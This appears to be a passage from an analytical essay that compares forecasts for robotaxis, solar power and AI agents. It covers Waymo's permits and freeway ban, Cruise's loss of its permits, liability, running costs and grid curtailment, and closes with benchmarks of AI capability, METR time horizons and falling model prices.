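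The mileage requirement can screen out bad systems but can't prove that a car is safe. By the zero-failure formula, 50,000 miles without a failure shows only that failures happen less often than about once every 17,000 miles. Human drivers have a reported injury about once every 1.3 million miles. The DMV therefore has to rely mostly on the safety case.

A deployment permit covers a stated operational design domain, and the company needs a new approval before operating outside it. Waymo has been through the CPUC's part of this process four times. The dates below come from *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (Huneycutt, 2026), which approved the latest expansion.

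| What Waymo applied for | Filed | Approved | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| First paid driverless service, in San Francisco and part of San Mateo County | 12 December 2022 | 10 August 2023 | 241 |
| Parts of Los Angeles and more of the San Francisco Peninsula | 19 January 2024 | 1 March 2024 | 42 |
| More of the Peninsula, including San José | 26 March 2025 | 19 May 2025 | 54 |
| More of northern and southern California, and a new vehicle, the Ojai | 28 January 2026 | 14 August 2026 | 198 |

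Cities have little say over permits. San Diego's transit agency objected to Waymo's last application because stalled cars might block its trolleys, and it argued that local governments should decide whether to accept the service. The agency's taxi committee warned about lost jobs. CPUC staff replied that they could judge only whether Waymo's passenger plan met the existing rules, that the DMV was responsible for road safety, and that policy questions belonged in a separate proceeding.

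### How Cruise lost its permits

On 10 August 2023 the CPUC allowed Cruise and Waymo to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. Over the next few days Cruise's cars froze at junctions and blocked emergency crews, and one collided with a fire engine. Under the rules at the time, the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit. It got Cruise to halve its fleet voluntarily instead.

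On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian and fled. The impact threw her in front of a Cruise car, which hit her and stopped. The software then misclassified the crash as a side collision, and the car started pulling over to reach a safe stop, which dragged her about 20 feet and added to her injuries.

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. By then the company was also accused of misleading officials by pausing the crash video before it showed the dragging. On 26 October Cruise stopped its driverless cars in every other state, though no other state had ordered it to. In November it recalled 950 cars for a software update and its chief executive resigned. In December it dismissed about a quarter of its staff.

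Cruise never regained permission to drive in California without a human driver. It resumed testing with safety drivers in Arizona and Texas in 2024, but General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. Government fines for the crash and its aftermath totaled about $2.1 million, but the loss of trust and of more than a year's progress hurt Cruise far more.

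California's new rules reflect this episode. The DMV can now limit how many cars a company runs, or which roads, hours and weather they can drive in, instead of suspending the whole permit. Police officers can also report a driverless car's traffic violations to the DMV through the manufacturer, but the California State Assembly points out that these notices carry no set penalty. A human driver would get a fine and, after enough violations, lose their licence.

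### Waymo's freeway ban

In April 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a freeway ramp and entered construction zones, once on 11 April and five times on 19 April, according to Waymo's own account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made changes. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into lanes where construction was under way. The software had either failed to recognize the construction zone or given too much weight to avoiding other hazards. *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) quotes a rider who said the car had "blasted through cones" and driven away from the police.

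Waymo stopped its freeway rides the next day, and on 8 June its safety board decided on a recall. The recall covered all 3,871 Waymo vehicles that could drive on freeways without a human, and the report puts the share with the defect at 100%. Waymo owns all of these vehicles and finished updating their software by 29 June, without sending any to a garage.

Waymo's cars began returning to freeways on 25 June, and freeway rides for passengers resumed at the end of July, first in Phoenix. On 5 November three cars entered a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day another tried to pass police cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer had to swerve in front of it, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026).

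On 11 November the DMV declared an "imminent hazard to public safety" and barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. The agency cited Waymo's "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones" despite the earlier fixes (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026). The order covers both of Waymo's driverless permits, for testing and for deployment (MyNewsLA, *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*, 2026). It applies only in California, but Waymo also stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

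*What California regulators want from Waymo* (Nusca, 2026) reports that the ban was still in place on 19 November. To have it lifted, Waymo must show that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The DMV has given no timetable. Meanwhile, Waymo is testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

Waymo's low average crash rate on city streets didn't protect its freeway service from one visible, repeated kind of failure. Even if that rate had covered freeways, the DMV would have had good reason to act, because workers in a closed lane are on foot and rely on drivers to stay out. An average over millions of ordinary miles is weak evidence of how a car behaves near them. Waymo had also told regulators that it had fixed the problem.

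The software update may still have helped a great deal. The recall report describes 13 incursions in the 37 days from 11 April to 18 May, while the DMV named three in the 14 weeks after freeway rides resumed. That would be a fall of about 90% in the daily rate. The comparison is rough because there may have been other incidents, nobody has published the number of freeway miles, and counting from the first reported incident makes the earlier rate look higher. Even a tenfold improvement might not have been enough to keep the permit.

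Several cars also failed together. The state can punish seven people who drive into a construction zone and leave other drivers alone, but seven incursions by Waymo's cars look more like one driver repeating a mistake, because the cars all run much the same software.

Waymo can fairly object that the November construction incident caused no collision or injury, and that some passengers who lose their freeway ride will travel with a human driver instead, which may be more dangerous. The DMV's new powers limited the disruption by allowing Waymo to keep operating on other roads. Under the old rules, the DMV would have had to negotiate with Waymo or suspend the whole service.

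Waymo has recalled its software for other failures. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* describes a car that slowed to 5 miles an hour for a school bus in September 2025, then drove on before the bus had withdrawn its stop sign. In May 2026, Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because they might drive onto flooded roads, according to NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026).

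### How much of the delay did regulation cause?

Critics often blame regulators for the slow progress of self-driving cars. R Street Institute's *Robotaxis Make Headway in California* (2026), an opinion piece from a free-market think tank, calls the state's permitting notoriously slow. If permitting rules like California's were the main obstacle, driverless services should have arrived much earlier in states without them.

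Texas is the best test of whether permit rules delayed driverless cars. From September 2017 it let companies run them without a special permit, as long as the cars were insured, carried a recording device and could obey traffic law. It also barred cities from adding their own rules. Yet Waymo opened its Austin service only in March 2025, 19 months after California had approved paid rides in San Francisco. A later Texas law requires state authorization for commercial driverless services, but it took effect after Waymo had opened in four of the state's metropolitan areas.

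Arizona has asked companies for little more than a written statement that their cars meet certain conditions. The first public service opened there in 2020, almost three years before San Francisco's paid service. Some of that gap may be due to California's rules, but San Francisco is also much harder to drive in than the suburbs of Phoenix. Permissive states can also withdraw permission. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, and Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing eight days later.

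Google's cars could already drive on freeways under supervision by 2013, according to Understanding AI, a newsletter. Arizona's rules would have allowed driverless freeway rides years before California's did, but Waymo evidently wasn't ready to offer them. It announced the rides for Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles at the same time, in November 2025 (Moran 2025, *Waymo robotaxis to drive on US freeways for the first time*).

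Eight of the first ten metropolitan areas Waymo served were in Arizona, Texas, Georgia and Florida, where permission is easy to get, so strict rules may have influenced where it expanded. But California's rules, the most detailed in the country, haven't kept Waymo from building its largest business there. More than half of its fleet was in the state in September 2026.

The CPUC's four reviews took 535 days in total, and the longest took eight months. Waymo kept operating in areas it had already opened while it waited to expand. Even if DMV review had doubled the wait for each application, the longest wait would have been about 16 months. Forecasts of widespread service by 2020 or 2021 were off by much more than that.

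In some places, though, the law has been a barrier. California banned driverless heavy trucks until April 2026, and companies must now complete 500,000 miles at each stage of testing. A forecast for New York needs to consider politics as well as software. The state has required a human driver, so Waymo had to put specialists behind the wheel when it began testing in New York City in 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed allowing driverless services outside the city but withdrew the plan in February 2026 because it lacked support in the legislature.

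Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires self-driving cars to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, a higher standard than the average driver. Most of the regulatory system is due to start in 2027, though the government planned to allow small commercial pilots from spring 2026. A taxi-like service also needs consent from the local licensing authority (in London, the transport authority), and San Diego wanted a similar say.

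In China, city governments have issued most of the permits and have often competed to attract the companies. This strong support didn't put China far ahead. Wuhan and Chongqing allowed Baidu to charge for rides without staff in the car in August 2022, two months after Cruise first charged for such rides in San Francisco.

Much of the world outside the United States and China follows United Nations vehicle rules, under which a government must approve each type of vehicle before anyone can sell it. A UN regulation has covered automated lane keeping, a Level 3 function, since 2021. It initially applied only up to 60 kilometres an hour, and countries later raised the limit to 130. Hardly anyone has bought a car with this function, so legal permission was not enough to create a market. In January 2026 a UN working party approved draft rules for automated driving in general, which rely on a safety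 case and audits of the manufacturer.

These comparisons could miss some indirect effects. Much of the industry develops its cars in California, so delays there may slow services elsewhere, and companies may hold back in Texas because they fear a federal investigation after a crash. But regulation may also make people more willing to accept the cars. In a 2026 poll that the California State Assembly cites, 81% of Americans were concerned about sharing the road with driverless cars, and 61% said minimum government safety requirements would address their concerns. Regulation probably explains months of delay in California and years in a few other places, but only a small part of why the forecasts for 2020 failed.

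### Who pays when nobody is driving

After an ordinary crash, the insurer of the driver at fault usually pays. When a driverless taxi causes a crash, the obvious party to sue is the company. Waymo owns its cars, runs the service and writes the software, so it can't easily blame anyone else. Liability would be harder to assign for a privately owned driverless car, because the owner, the car maker and the software supplier might all be different.

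Proving fault can also be difficult, because a victim who claims that a product was defective may have to pay experts to examine the software. The legal scholar William Widen and Philip Koopman have proposed a simpler rule, under which the manufacturer would be liable if a human who drove the same way would have been negligent. In Britain, a 2018 law already spares victims much of this work by making the insurer of a car that was driving itself pay them first. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. Waymo is working with the insurer Allianz Partners on claims and insurance for the services it plans in London and Munich.

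Cruise settled out of court with the pedestrian its car had dragged, reportedly for between $8 million and $12 million. The driver who hit her first had left the scene, so no one else was there to share the cost.

When a human is supervising, much of the blame falls on that person. After Herzberg's death, prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, but the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment. In 2025 a Florida jury considered a crash in which a Tesla on Autopilot, a Level 2 system, killed a 22-year-old woman after its driver reached for a dropped phone. The jury assigned two-thirds of the fault to the driver and one-third to Tesla. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, but the jury added $200 million in punitive damages.

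One award of that size would cost about 90 cents a mile if spread over the 271 million driverless miles Waymo had covered by June 2026. The Cruise settlement, assuming it was $10 million, would cost under 4 cents a mile. Most crashes cost far less than either, so the average cost may be low, but a small company might not survive one very large award. Removing the driver moves nearly all of this risk to the company, which is a good reason to be more cautious about a launch than about a demonstration.

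### Why regulation affected solar differently

Once a laboratory has tested a solar panel model against electrical and fire safety standards, the manufacturer can sell millions of copies without a licence that depends on how the panels perform later. Most later decisions concern single projects. A building office may take months to approve one roof, or a grid operator may take years to connect one large plant, while the same panels are installed elsewhere.

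Total solar capacity is easier to forecast when permit delays are spread across many independent projects. Suppose that 1,000 solar projects of equal size each have a 20% chance of being delayed past the end of the year by a permit. If the delays are independent, about 20% of the planned capacity will be late, with a typical error of just over 1 percentage point. If one regulator has a 20% chance of stopping a self-driving company's whole service, the company will lose either all of that service or none of it. National policy can still hit many solar projects at once, as China's tariff change did in 2025.

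Governments have occasionally blocked particular panels. From 2022 the United States held up imports it suspected of containing materials made with forced labour in Xinjiang, but developers could still buy panels from other suppliers.

The closest solar equivalent to Waymo's recall happened in Germany. Grid rules had required small solar systems to switch off whenever the grid's frequency rose above 50.2 hertz. The rule was harmless while there were few such systems, but by 2011 there were so many that switching them all off at once could have destabilized the European grid. In 2012 the government ordered changes to about 315,000 systems. The systems kept generating until technicians reached them, and Germany installed 7.6 GW of new solar that year, then a national record.

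## Running costs and the surrounding system

Driverless vehicles can cost more to run than vehicles with drivers, even where they are permitted. Goldman Sachs' *Robotaxis Are Forecast to Become a $400 Billion Market in 2035* (2026) estimates that a driverless truck in the United States cost $8.56 a mile in 2025, compared with $2.55 for a truck with a driver. The bank expects driverless trucks to become competitive in 2028.

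Some earlier comparisons left out most of the extra cost of automation. *Automated and Connected Driving* (2024) assumed that automation adds €20,000 to the price of a truck, and found that the truck breaks even once it drives itself for half its distance. Goldman Sachs puts the extra cost today at $125,000 to $150,000.

### What replaces the driver

In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven self-driving companies about their remote staff. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) describes 12-hour day and night shifts for the people who support Aurora's trucks. Waymo's reply lists the workers it needs in each city: mechanics, electricians for the chargers, depot builders, people who get the cars ready for passengers, security guards, and professional drivers who test the software. After a collision, remote staff talk to the police and arrange towing. McKinsey's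 *The road to affordable autonomous mobility* adds regular sensor checks and recalibration to the work required.

These costs grow in different ways.

| Cost | Grows with | What could lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle, sensors and computers | each car | mass production, simpler designs |
| Charging, tyres, repairs and insurance | each mile | fewer empty miles, fewer crashes |
| Cleaning and sensor checks | each day a car works | automated depots |
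| Remote assistance | each mile | software that needs help less often |
| Depots and chargers | each city and its fleet | sharing with other operators |
| Mapping, local testing and permits | each city | better tools, experienced launch teams |
| Software development | the company as a whole | more rides to spread it over |

### The cost of a ride

The cost of a ride depends on how far the car drives to provide it. In the third quarter of 2026, Waymo's cars gave 4.08 million rides in California and drove 33.3 million miles, according to state data reported by Hubbard. The cars averaged 8.2 miles per ride, with a passenger aboard for only 4.25 of them.

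Estimates of the cost per mile vary widely. FutureSearch's *Waymo Profitability Forecast* (2026) cites Morgan Stanley's figure of roughly $1.40 for Waymo. McKinsey's *Getting on board with shared autonomous mobility* puts the full cost at $8.20 for a fleet of 1,000 vehicles in a typical American city. BCG's *Here at last the evolution of the robotaxi* gives $5 to $10 per kilometre for a new service. The table multiplies each estimate by 8.2 miles.

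| Estimate | Cost per mile driven | Cost per ride |
|---|---|---|
| Morgan Stanley, running a Waymo | $1.40 | $11 |
| McKinsey, vehicle only | $1.64 | $13 |
| McKinsey, vehicle and local operations | $5.78 | $47 |
| McKinsey, full cost | $8.20 | $67 |
| BCG, new service | $8 to $16 | $66 to $131 |

Much of the disagreement is about what to count. McKinsey's full cost includes launch teams and central computing, which Morgan Stanley's figure probably leaves out. But McKinsey's vehicle cost alone is higher than Morgan Stanley's figure, which also covers remote staff, so the two firms must also disagree about the cars themselves or how much they drive.

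FutureSearch estimates that Waymo earns roughly $130 million a quarter from rides. At 500,000 rides a week, that is about $20 a ride. Waymo therefore makes about $9 on a ride by Morgan Stanley's estimate of its costs and loses $47 by McKinsey's.

Alphabet's accounts give an upper limit on the cost of a Waymo ride. Its Other Bets division, which includes Waymo, had revenue of $372 million and an operating loss of $2.05 billion in the third quarter, according to Hong, so it spent about $2.4 billion. Waymo gave roughly 7 million rides nationwide that quarter, if its cars elsewhere were as busy as those in California. The division therefore spent about $350 per Waymo ride. The true cost is lower because the division has other businesses and much of Waymo's spending is on software for future rides.

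According to Futurism's *Self-Driving Profits*, the bank HSBC expects robotaxis to break even on cash flow seven to eight years after launch, and thinks others have overlooked the cost of parking, charging, cleaning and remote staff. BCG estimates that an operator needs 15,000 to 20,000 vehicles to break even, while Waymo has about 3,800.

### Empty miles

In California, 47.9% of Waymo's miles had no rider aboard in the third quarter, up from 41.1% in the second. Fares have to cover these miles too:

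cost per paid mile = cost per mile driven ÷ (1 − empty share)

At $1.40 per mile driven, the cost per paid mile rose 13%, from $2.38 to $2.69. At McKinsey's $8.20 per mile driven, the same 13% rise adds $1.82 per paid mile. The formula overstates the effect on costs such as depot rent, which stay the same however far the cars drive.

Hubbard suggests three possible reasons for the increase. The fleet may have grown faster than demand, cars may have been running in preparation for new areas, and the gradual return to freeways may have left cars in the wrong places. Only the first would be a lasting problem, and the data aren't enough to tell them apart. The empty share had previously fallen from 55% to about 42% as the service matured.

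Human ride-hail drivers also had no passenger for about 39% of their miles in California in 2018, according to the state's air regulator. But companies such as Uber leave most of that cost to the drivers, who pay for their own cars and fuel, while Waymo has to cover it all itself.

### Remote assistance

All seven companies refused to tell Senator Edward J. Markey how often their remote staff step in, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. California's data give a partial answer for Waymo, whose cars stopped for remote help 161,824 times in the third quarter, about 4 times per 100 rides or once every 206 miles.

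The rate was 4.9 stops per 1,000 miles in both the second and third quarters. Because the cars drove more miles per ride, stops per 100 rides rose from about 3.3 to 4.0. Waymo told the senator that better software had "materially reduced" requests per mile over time. That could still be true, since two quarters is a short period and a request doesn't always involve a stop. Waymo says its cars resolve most requests themselves before a person answers.

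Remote staff are a small part of the cost of a ride. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 on duty at any time for more than 3,000 vehicles and 400,000 rides a week. That is 11,760 hours of work a week, or 1.8 minutes per ride. At an assumed $30 an hour, remote help costs 88 cents per ride, or about 9 cents a mile. The true figure is probably lower, because half of them are in the Philippines. According to China Daily, Morgan Stanley puts remote operators at under 5% of Waymo's vehicle-level costs, which would be less than 7 cents a mile.

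Waymo has about 43 vehicles per person on duty, far above the average of 6 that Goldman Sachs assumes for today and also above the 26 it expects in 2035. Some of Waymo's cars are always charging or parked, so the ratio for cars on the road is lower. Regulators can also set the ratio. China long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles, according to Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents*, but has since relaxed the rule.

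Waymo would save less than a dollar per ride if its cars never needed help. The San Francisco power cut showed that it also needs enough staff for days when more cars than usual need help.

### What gets cheaper with production

Sensors have become much cheaper. Google's early cars carried a rotating lidar that cost about $75,000 and measured distances with laser light. In 2017 Waymo said its own design cost 90% less. *Automated and Connected Driving* puts a complete set of sensors at $20,000: $4,000 for eight cameras, $6,000 for two radars and $10,000 for three lidars. These figures are for different devices, so they aren't a reliable basis for calculating a learning rate.

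Complete vehicles were once far too expensive to replace drivers. *Regulating TNCs* (2019) calculated that a driverless car had to cost less than $55,000 a year to compete with a human driver who supplied the car and worked 2,000 hours. The company Drive.ai was charging $14,000 a month for each vehicle, or $168,000 a year. A driverless car can work longer hours than a person, but at that price it would have had to work more than 16 hours every day to match the driver's hourly cost.

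FutureSearch estimates that each of Waymo's Jaguars costs $150,000 to $200,000 with its equipment. Waymo's newer vehicle, the Ojai, is based on a Chinese-built car that costs about $32,000, and it carries 42% fewer sensors. FutureSearch calculates that a $32,000 vehicle could pay for itself in three or four months, but this excludes the sensors, the computers, and American import duties of nearly 127%, which would add about $41,000 if they applied to the whole price.

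Suppose a finished Ojai costs $100,000 and a Jaguar $175,000. If each lasts 300,000 miles, the Ojai saves 25 cents a mile, or about $2 per ride. If each lasts 500,000 miles, it saves 15 cents a mile, or a little over $1 per ride. The saving is useful relative to Morgan Stanley's estimate of the total cost, but very small relative to McKinsey's.

Goldman Sachs expects depreciation, the value a vehicle loses as it ages, to fall from 35 cents a mile in 2025 to 14 cents in 2035. It expects the world's robotaxi fleet to grow from 7,000 to 6 million over the same period, or 9.7 doublings. Together, these forecasts imply a learning rate of about 9%, less than half that of solar panels. The low rate is plausible because much of a robotaxi is an ordinary car, which manufacturers have been improving for more than a century. BCG expects a fleet of only 700,000 to 3 million. At the low end, the same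 learning rate would leave depreciation at about 19 cents a mile.

Costs that arise in each city fall more slowly. BCG estimates that starting commercial service in a new American city takes up to two years and $15 million to $30 million, mostly for software, connectivity and mapping. It expects this cost to fall by about half over the next decade. A fleet of 300 cars making 20 trips a day each would provide about 11 million rides in five years, so the launch would cost about $1.40 to $2.70 per ride.

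McKinsey expects the total cost to fall from $8.20 a mile to about $1.30 by 2035, assuming large-scale operations. It gives possible reductions of about 85% for vehicles, 85% for global costs and 70% for local operations. These would bring the total only to $1.85, so the forecast must also rely on larger fleets. At $1.85, local operations would make up two-thirds of the cost, up from half today. Similarly, as solar panels became cheap, the rest of the plant became the larger expense.

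### How solar strains the grid

The first solar plants on a grid add very little to its other costs. They use power lines that have spare capacity, and gas plants burn less fuel while the sun shines. The same gas plants take over after sunset, so the owner of the panels doesn't have to provide storage.

Problems begin when solar can meet most of the demand at noon. Suppose a grid needs 50 GW at noon on a mild spring Sunday, and 10 GW comes from plants that can't easily shut down for a few hours. The grid can then use 40 GW of solar power. If its panels can produce 20 GW, none is wasted. If they can produce 60 GW, the grid operator has to turn off a third of the output, which engineers call curtailment. Adding another solar plant would then waste more than a third of the new plant's potential output at that hour, because the grid couldn't use any of it.

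Curtailment affects the cost of solar power in the same way that empty miles affect the cost of a ride:

cost per unit used = cost per unit available ÷ (1 − curtailed share)

If operators curtail 10% of the electricity from a plant that produces it for $60 per MWh, each MWh used costs $67. It would cost $115 if they curtailed a share as high as the share of Waymo's driving done without passengers. California's grid operator curtailed about 3.4 TWh of wind and solar power in 2024. Most of it was solar, but the curtailed solar power was less than a tenth of the state's solar output.

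Solar plants also lower their own selling price. In a wholesale electricity market, the most expensive plant needed to meet demand usually sets the price for all of them. This is often a gas plant, but around noon on sunny days solar can displace gas, and the price can fall to zero. It can go negative when some generators would rather pay to keep running than shut down. Germany had more than 450 hours of negative prices in 2024. Suppose a solar plant needs an average of $30 per MWh to cover its costs and gets $50 whenever gas sets the price. It loses money if it sells more than 40% of its output at a price of zero.

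Connecting solar farms to the grid also gets harder once the spare capacity runs out, because new projects have to wait for studies and grid upgrades. Developers can often build a solar farm in about a year, but a new long-distance power line can take ten. At the end of 2024, about 2,300 GW of proposed plants and batteries were waiting for a connection in the United States, well over the capacity of all the country's existing power plants. Developers will never build most of them, because many apply for more projects than they intend to finish, which makes the queue longer for everyone.

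Growth therefore becomes harder as solar succeeds, and these difficulties are the IEA's main reason for projecting a plateau. Putting better panels on sites that already have a connection would partly help. pv magazine reports that new panels are 40% more efficient than those of 2010. It also helps that about 80% of the growth in energy demand by 2035 will be in very sunny regions, according to TaiyangNews' *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035*. Much of the new demand there is for cooling, which people need most in hot, often sunny weather.

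### How cheaper batteries help

Batteries can store power at noon and release it in the evening, which reduces curtailment and raises the noon price. They can also make better use of a crowded power line by spreading a plant's output over more hours. At the 2026 average price of $117 per kilowatt-hour, a battery pack that charges and discharges every day for 15 years costs about $21 for each MWh it delivers. At the 2010 price, it would have cost about $270. Interest, energy losses and the rest of the storage plant add to both figures.

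California's battery capacity grew from about 0.5 GW in 2020 to more than 10 GW in 2024. Worldwide, the battery storage market grew an average of 90% a year over five years, according to TaiyangNews. The IEA expects about 135 GW of new storage a year through 2035, or 1 GW for every 4 GW of new solar in the same scenario. If the batteries can run for four hours at full power, they could store about a third of the new panels' average daily output.

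Batteries are much less useful for saving summer power for the winter. A pack that charged and discharged only once a year for 15 years would cost $7,800 per MWh delivered, because it would deliver 1/365 as much energy as one used daily. Batteries also become less profitable as more of them charge at noon and discharge in the evening, because this shrinks the difference between noon and evening power prices.

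### Early and late integration costs

Solar companies sold panels for decades before the grid needed much rebuilding. By the time curtailment became a serious problem, they were installing hundreds of gigawatts a year, and sales of phones and electric cars had already driven much of the fall in battery prices. Electricity customers, rather than solar companies, also usually cover much of the cost of new power lines.

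Some early users of solar power, such as the owners of satellites and remote telephone stations, had to pay for batteries from the start, but they needed little power.

A robotaxi company has to pay for depots, chargers, maps, testing, remote staff and, above all, software before its first paid ride in a city. BCG notes that some companies had to invest more than $10 billion in research and development before launching commercially. By comparison, launching in 15 cities at $30 million each would cost $450 million, less than 25% of what Alphabet's Other Bets segment, which includes Waymo, lost in the third quarter of 2026. To help cover such costs, Waymo raised $16 billion from investors in February 2026 and took its first loan, of $5 billion, in October.

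The timing of system costs helps explain why forecasts were too pessimistic about solar and too optimistic about self-driving cars. Energy modellers may have included storage in the cost of solar long before the grid needed it, while people who promised cheap robotaxis often counted the driver's wage as a saving and left out the cost of whatever would replace the driver.

Driverless cars could still run into problems as they become more common. If robotaxis replaced a tenth of all car travel and still drove 48% of their miles empty, each mile with a passenger would require 1.92 miles of driving, and total traffic would rise by about 9%. McKinsey warns that empty miles could make congestion worse, and BCG expects that regulators could limit how many robotaxis a company may add in each city.

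## What AI agents share with solar and with self-driving cars

An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out a task of many steps by itself. For example, it might look for a bug in a program, fix it and run the tests. Forecasters have made both kinds of mistake about agents. Most expected AI models to improve more slowly than they did, just as energy agencies underestimated solar panels. But some company leaders expected agents to work unsupervised, like employees, much sooner than they could, which is closer to what happened with driverless cars.

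### Capability and revenue beat most forecasts

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. Todd found that the general public and superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting world events) underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, while company leaders were a little too optimistic.

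| Forecast | Who made it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard maths problems, by the end of 2026 | Todd | 94% by September 2026 |
| 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competition programming, by the end of 2026 | Todd | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| AI completes 3-hour tasks 80% of the time by the end of 2026 | most forecasters | April 2026 |
| AI assists with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025 | most forecasters | 5.7% |
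| OpenAI and Anthropic together earn at a rate of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026 | superforecasters | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open maths problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054 | median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024 | September 2026 |

Todd had given a 7% chance that AI would solve such a problem by the end of 2027. That forecast has a Brier score of 0.86, close to the worst possible.

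He gives two reasons for his errors, and both resemble mistakes about solar. AI progress had sped up in 2024, but he couldn't tell whether this would last, so he often set his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread low scores. A model whose score rises from 2% to 4% has improved about as much as one that goes from 10% to 20%, but the first rise looks negligible. Solar's share of world electricity was just as easy to dismiss when it was doubling from a fraction of a percent.

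At least one prominent forecast of AI progress was too fast. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, described AI progress that speeds up until machines far surpass people. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, calculated that progress on its measurable predictions was at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later raised this estimate to about 75%. But the scenario's revenue forecast was too low. It put the largest AI company's annualized revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

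Customers also pay for AI they supervise closely, so high revenue doesn't mean that agents work unsupervised. Most forecasters expected no large effect on economic growth or employment by now, and Todd agrees they were right.

The benchmarks also cover some abilities better than others. The research group Epoch AI found that recent progress had sped up mainly in programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in these fields automatically, which makes it easier to train models for them. The speed-up may not extend to work that is harder to check.

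### Tasks that take people a day

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. It gives the same tasks to AI agents and fits an S-shaped curve to each agent's success rate, which falls as the tasks get longer. An agent's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The agent usually finishes several times faster than a person would.

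From 2019 to 2025, the longest time horizon doubled about every seven months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, which is a tenfold increase each year. The best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks.

Even specialists have trouble forecasting this measure. In January 2026 the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, gave a median forecast of a 24-hour time horizon by the end of the year, with a 60% chance that it would fall between 15 and 40 hours. A few weeks later METR estimated that a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had already reached about 12 hours. Cotra (2026) concluded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecast had been much too conservative. But the November figure is just above her original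 median, so she may have been about right the first time, though the newer tasks make the comparison rough.

The Opus estimate was also very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. METR had few long tasks. It had timed people on only 5 of the 31 that took eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest (METR, 2026).

A 50% success rate would be useless for a taxi, but an AI agent that succeeds on half the tasks of a given length can still be reliable on some of them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025 with a time horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks of about that length, it succeeded every time on a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A company that could recognize in advance the tasks where it always succeeds could delegate them quite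 safely, much as a robotaxi company keeps to streets its cars can handle. METR doesn't publish a 99% time horizon because it would need many more tasks to measure one, though it expects the trend to be similar.

Unlike most jobs, METR's tasks also come with complete instructions and a clear test of success. An employee relies on earlier conversations and knowledge of the company. METR recently added some tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

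### Lower prices and larger bills

The price of a fixed level of AI performance has fallen much faster than the price of solar panels. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* compared the prices of models that matched GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, on a general-knowledge test. In November 2022 such a model cost $20 per million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). By October 2024 the cheapest one cost $0.07, a fall of more than 99%. Solar panel prices, which fall by 11% a year, would take about 49 years to drop as far.

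Other price comparisons mix different levels of quality. CFG's *Beyond the AI hype* cites an OpenAI employee's figure of a 99% price drop in 18 months and contrasts it with the almost 40 years solar took, but does not specify that performance stayed the same.

Even a fair comparison with solar makes AI look somewhat better than it should. A watt from an old panel is as useful as a watt from a new one, but few people would still choose GPT-3.5 for serious work. Most buyers of agents want a recent model, and the prices of recent models fall less. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, costs $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, calls the model considerably cheaper than its predecessor.

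Total spending on AI can rise even as prices fall, because an agent uses far more tokens than a chatbot answering a question. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent usage a day in October at list prices, which is more than many researchers earn in a day. Cheaper panels also led to higher total spending on solar.

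### Right once and right every time

Very capable models still make occasional mistakes on easy tasks. To measure how often, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four. Questions in a family test the same skill but differ in details such as names or layout.

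The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The same five models averaged 86% on a stricter score, the probability that a model answers all four questions in a family correctly four times each.

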